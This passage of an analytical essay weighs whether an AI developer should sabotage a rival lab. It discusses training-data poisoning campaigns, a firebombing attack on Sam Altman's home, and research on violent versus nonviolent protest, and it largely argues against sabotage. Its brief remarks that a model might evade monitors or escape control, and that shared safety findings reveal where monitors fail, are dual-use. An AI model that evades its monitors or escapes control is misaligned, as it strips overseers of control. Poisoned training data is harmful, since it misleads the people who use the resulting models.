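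One commenter defended the campaign by arguing that every month in which AI is worse is a month gained for "a real action". This is the argument for delay again, but a worse model does not necessarily arrive later or pose less danger. A model trained on faulty code might write faulty code for a hospital and still be just as able to escape control.

Others have been more sympathetic to data poisoning in general. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up a bus seat and to workers who broke machinery in labour disputes. The second comparison is closer, because Parks acted openly and was arrested, whereas someone who hides errors in training data hopes that neither the company nor its users will notice.

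Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain damaged a model. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build training sets, stored 14 documents from the project's service in the first half of 2026. Most of the service's output that they checked by hand contained errors, and publicly available filters often failed to remove it, which counts against the prediction that filtering would be trivial. But they did not train a model on the material and could not test the private filters that AI companies use.

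AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a different group, members of a Reddit forum, posted a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and that the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated it for a while. The error seems to have been corrected since. Misleading a search summary about one news item falls far short of slowing AI development.

### Facts that would change the answer

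The effect of stopping a project may depend most on how much its staff already know. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that a strike is most likely to discourage a country that has barely begun a nuclear programme, because rebuilding may seem too expensive and suppliers may be hard to find. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has more people with a stake in continuing, so an attack may speed up its programme. The brief presents this pattern cautiously because it counts only three such attacks in history: on the Norwegian heavy-water plant, on Osirak and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

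Frontier labs are poor targets by this standard, since their engineers have already trained many systems. A small group with one unusual idea, little money and no published work would be easier to stop for good. But outsiders would be less likely to know such a group existed, or to have good evidence that its idea was dangerous.

It also matters who would lead after lab B. An attack that caused only a short delay might still lower the danger if the next lab were more careful, but it could raise the danger if that lab were less careful. The next lab might also publish its model's weights, and then no government could get the model withdrawn, because copies would be on computers all over the world.

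A long lead makes sabotage more effective, but it also makes persuasion easier. If lab B were two years ahead, it could spend a year testing its safeguards and still finish first, so its managers would have less reason to refuse the delay than if a competitor were seven weeks behind. An official would also have time to investigate before anyone else reached the same point.

A government that wanted to limit AI could also do so through an irreplaceable supplier. It would have to watch one company instead of hundreds of data centres, and it could stop sales with an order, then lift the order if the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared. Dependence on a single supplier is therefore a good reason to ask for controls on that supplier, and it makes destroying the supplier harder to justify as necessary.

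Sabotage would have the clearest advantage over these alternatives if lab B were far ahead, about to finish, unwilling to wait and beyond the reach of any government, if no copies of its work existed elsewhere, and if a remedy were nearly ready. The developer at lab A would struggle to establish most of this from outside, since labs don't tell competitors details such as where they keep their backups.

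## What an attack does to trust and to the cause of safety

An attack that did not delay a project could still do lasting harm, because later safety efforts need labs, governments and the public to trust the people who warn them. No AI researcher is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a frontier lab out of fear of extinction, so the evidence about how people would react comes from activists, experiments and older political campaigns.

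### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had travelled from Texas. Later that morning, according to the complaint, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

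Officers say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and the risk from AI. Its writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed what seemed to be the names and addresses of AI executives, directors and investors. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay called "A Eulogy for Man" from a blog in his name. The essay compares building a superior AI to conquests in which advanced civilisations destroyed weaker ones, and praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas.

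Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which can legally include an incendiary device. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US Attorney in San Francisco promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

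Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and that prosecutors have inflated a property crime. Courthouse News reported that the prosecution complained that most of the doctor's report it received was blacked out, and that Ward answered that the defence did not yet have to hand over more. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

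### What the case can show about researchers

Moreno-Gama was not an AI researcher. He worked at a pizzeria and attended community college, Ward told reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. He also had little connection to the organised safety movement. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events.

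We can therefore learn almost nothing from the case about how often AI researchers misjudge a project, or how many of them would break the law. It also isn't good evidence about ordinary people who fear extinction. Suppose ten million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of responding with violence. The chance that at least one does is about 63%, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

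If the allegations are true, the case shows that an argument about extinction can help shape an attack by someone with no special knowledge of AI. Psychosis may explain part of what happened, but it would not explain why the target was Altman. A researcher who publishes a warning cannot control who reads it, and a public statement that one particular lab is about to kill everyone gives an unstable reader a target.

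### The alarm over Sam Kirchner

Five months earlier, the threat seemed to come from inside the protest movement. Sam Kirchner had co-founded Stop AI, the group that blockaded OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. In a statement that appears with WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, the group accused Kirchner of renouncing nonviolence and of assaulting another member who refused him access to money. That member feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him and told the police about its concerns.

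On the morning of 21 November 2025, members of Stop AI found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", although the group said it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, and to take off their badges and avoid wearing the company's logo when they left. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing when Goldman (2026) described the case in *Pause AI and Stop AI* the following April.

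Stop AI also alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Separately, a safety advocate who is sharply critical of the industry phoned companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner. These people thought the companies were endangering the world, but they helped protect the companies' employees. Such warnings are easier to give, and more likely to be believed, if the two sides are still talking. A lab that treated everyone who fears extinction as a possible attacker might lose warnings from some of the people best placed to notice a real attacker.

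### Who took the blame

The groups that warn of extinction condemned the April attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI disclosed that Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when someone told him it would.

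These groups were blamed even though they condemned the attack. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, should look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney also criticised "incendiary rhetoric", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even if it never calls for violence.

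Weiss-Blatt's causal claim is plausible, but it applies to more people than she names. AI executives have also said that their technology might end humanity, and Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) partly blames the labs for public fear. Even if the warnings do lead to violence, they could still be true.

Warnings might carry less risk if they gave frightened people something lawful to do. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, finds that people behind past violence against technology commonly believed that a technology was doing concentrated harm, that institutions would not listen, and that certain visible individuals were responsible. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements there would be isolated, desperate people with nobody urging restraint. But Moreno-Gama had already found two such groups,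 whose rules kept talk of violence off their forums, and if the charges are true, he still turned to violence.

OpenAI staff disagreed about how to respond. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping all the critics together as doomers, though he softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks. The exchange suggests that someone inside a lab could still defend its critics a week after the attack.

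### Whether anything measurable changed

It is hard to say whether the attack changed public opinion, because Americans were already turning against AI for other reasons. A July Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, mentions layoffs, the spread of data centres and hacking tools, and describes young people leaving their careers to join the opposition. The movement evidently survived the attack, but might have grown faster without it. Ordinary polls could easily miss the difference, because two separate surveys of 1,000 people can't reliably detect a change of less than about four percentage points.

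Duffy found posts that called the attack justified and its perpetrator a hero. A few posts do not show what the public thinks, but they could encourage an imitator. Local officials were also targets. Three days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note against data centres. Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

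No change in AI law clearly followed from the attack. Congress considered several AI bills later that year, but the break-in at Hugging Face more clearly prompted the AI Kill Switch Act than the attack at Altman's house did. A judge ordered Moreno-Gama to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he was ever released. The effect on the labs is also unclear, because companies seldom publish their security arrangements and OpenAI had for some time been advising staff to hide their badges.

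The attack did not close the labs to outside scrutiny. Later in 2026, METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. But the man accused of the attack was an outsider with no connection to evaluators, and an attack by a safety researcher would probably alarm the labs much more.

### What happens to violent campaigns

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. The best-known support for this claim is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Mainly nonviolent campaigns fully succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later found that both had become less effective. In the 2010s, fewer than 34% of nonviolent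 campaigns and about 8% of violent ones succeeded.

These rates do not by themselves prove that violence causes failure, because people may turn to violence where success is already unlikely. Suppose tactics make no difference, and any campaign has a 90% chance of beating a weak government and a 10% chance of beating a strong one. If 54% of nonviolent campaigns but only 20% of violent ones faced weak governments, their success rates would still be about 53% and 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this by comparing campaigns that faced similar governments, and the nonviolent ones still succeeded more often, though no such comparison can remove every difference between the campaigns.

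People may also describe a campaign differently once it has won. A violent group that takes power can frighten people out of calling it violent, or direct their anger at the violence of its opponents. Citizens of a new state may remember its founders as liberators. Historians can correct for some of this, but public memory may make violence look less successful than it was.

The reason for the difference matters more to the developer than the exact rates. The nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data averaged about 200,000 participants, and the violent ones about 50,000. Police and officials become less willing to obey orders because large crowds include their relatives, neighbours and colleagues. The equivalent at lab B would be engineers who refuse to continue. Secret sabotage gives those engineers no reason to join in and a strong reason to side with their managers.

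### What observers think of the cause

Experiments can separate the effects of tactics from those of circumstances. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined studies in which people with no part in a dispute read about real or invented protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

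Violent protest had no statistically significant effect on support (*d* = −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), which is compatible with a modest loss, no change or a small gain. Orazani and colleagues therefore give good reason to think that violence forgoes the benefits of peaceful protest, but weaker reason to think that it makes a cause less popular than before. Participants in such experiments also react within minutes to a short article, and have not lived with the violence.

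Election results suggest that the loss can be serious. Commons Library's *Protest Movements* describes a study of 1960s American civil rights protests by the political scientist Omar Wasow. Places with nonviolent protests tended to vote more for the Democrats, in line with the protesters' aims, while places with violent protests moved towards the Republicans. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review of the research, accepts the main conclusions of one optimistic survey of protest outcomes but argues that the survey overstated the strength of some of its evidence.

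A developer who sabotaged an AI project might not win people over by arguing afterwards that sabotage was effective, because many people do not think effectiveness is decisive. In *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, Dahlum reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, in which nonviolent tactics greatly increased support relative to violent ones. This was mainly because people thought nonviolence was morally right in itself, and less because they expected it to work.

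### When radicals help moderates

One reader of the 2026 essay on law argued that unlawful violence could work like a hunger strike, by showing that some people take the danger seriously enough to risk everything. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderate wing more credible. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect.

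In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. When the radicals used tactics such as violence or destroying property, people supported the moderates more, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

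A survey in Britain found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. But Just Stop Oil's protest was peaceful, and its members acted openly and accepted arrest.

The evidence from larger campaigns is less encouraging. Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock compared mass nonviolent movements that had an armed group fighting alongside them with those that had none. On average, an armed group had no direct effect on whether the movement won, but it was associated with lower participation, which made success less likely.

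The experiments give good reason to doubt that one violent act would necessarily ruin the cause of AI safety. The public can tell PauseAI from an attacker, and may even listen to PauseAI more after an attack. But this effect depends on people seeing two separate groups. A developer at lab A who attacked lab B would have the same training as the moderate safety researchers the labs employ, and may have signed the same open letters. A legislator could still regard those researchers as moderAtes by comparison, while lab B's managers worried that one of them would attack next.

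### Whether covert sabotage would cost less trust

Quietly damaging lab B's work would frighten people less than a firebomb. Nobody need be injured, and the public might regard the saboteur as a whistleblower who went too far. If nobody found out, there would be no scandal, but the saboteur can't count on that. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, it reaches 41% over five years. Even undiscovered sabotage could do harm, because managers might blame an innocent colleague or a foreign government for a failure they couldn't explain.

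The aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks shows what can happen when a trusted insider acts alone without violence. In 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), secretly copied files about its surveillance programmes and gave them to journalists. Two years later, Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The NSA also tightened its security. Its director announced plans to cut system administrators by about 90%, and the agency began to require two people for some sensitive tasks.

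Snowden gained public support because the files gave people information they could judge for themselves, and because he identified himself within days. Sabotage would probably lead lab B to impose the same restrictions on its staff without informing the public of anything. A campaign such as Poison Fountain hides its members but at least announces its purpose, which a lone developer who stayed silent would not do.

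*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that labs would respond to violence by keeping people who sympathise with safety concerns away from their leaders. It also warns that opponents could stage an attack and blame the safety movement, which would struggle to prove its innocence. Neither prediction has data behind it, but the first would fit covert sabotage even better than violence, because a lab can keep out a violent stranger with locked doors but has to limit what trusted researchers can do to protect itself against one of them.

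A single act of sabotage could change whether a manager hires researchers who worry about extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labs employ 2,000 researchers who are deeply worried about extinction, and none has ever sabotaged anything. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a rare risk, adds one imaginary saboteur and one imaginary non-saboteur to the record, which puts the chance that the next such researcher is a saboteur at 1 in 2,002. If one of the 2,000 had committed sabotage, the estimate would double to 2 in 2,002. If sabotage would cost a lab $1.5 billion, the expected loss from hiring another such researcher would rise from about $750,000 to about $1.5 million. A lab that valued the researcher's work at $1 million would have hired them before the sabotage but not after, even though the other 1,999 had done nothing wrong.

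A lab would be more likely to restrict access than to stop hiring. But safety researchers often need deep access, because they study a model's internal workings and look for ways around its safeguards. If lab B let them see only finished models, they would find fewer of the faults that the developer fears.

### What the labs would stop telling each other

Lab B could also reasonably suspect that lab A had ordered the attack, because the developer works for lab A and lab A would profit from the damage. If lab A's directors denied it, lab B couldn't tell from the denial whether they were being honest. The two companies might end up in court, with their lawyers advising everybody to say nothing.

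Much of the safety information that labs could usefully share would also help a saboteur. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each learned something about the other's weaknesses. If a lab warns others that a model has evaded its monitors, they learn what to look for, but an attacker who sees the warning also learns where the monitors fail. A lab can share such information if it believes that employees at the other labs will use it to fix their own systems. If one of those employees carried out an attack, the lab would have good reason to send only harmless summaries.

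A shared enemy might bring the labs together instead. Fierce competitors still warn each other about criminals, and after an attack labs A and B might set up a joint security team. The labs would then probably share more about suspicious people and less about faults in their own models. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* warns that hostility can lead to conflict and then to catastrophe, though it concedes that it is hard to tell how large this effect is compared with the benefits of open discussion.

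Supporters of sabotage can argue that trust is worthless if everyone is dead, and they would be right to accept the loss of cooperation if lab B's system were certainly lethal and the attack would certainly stop it. But other labs would still be working on similar systems, and preventing them from causing the same catastrophe would require the cooperation that the attack had damaged. Most of what the developer has heard about lab B also came from former colleagues, who would be much less willing to talk after an attack, so the next warning about a dangerous project would be based on even weaker evidence.
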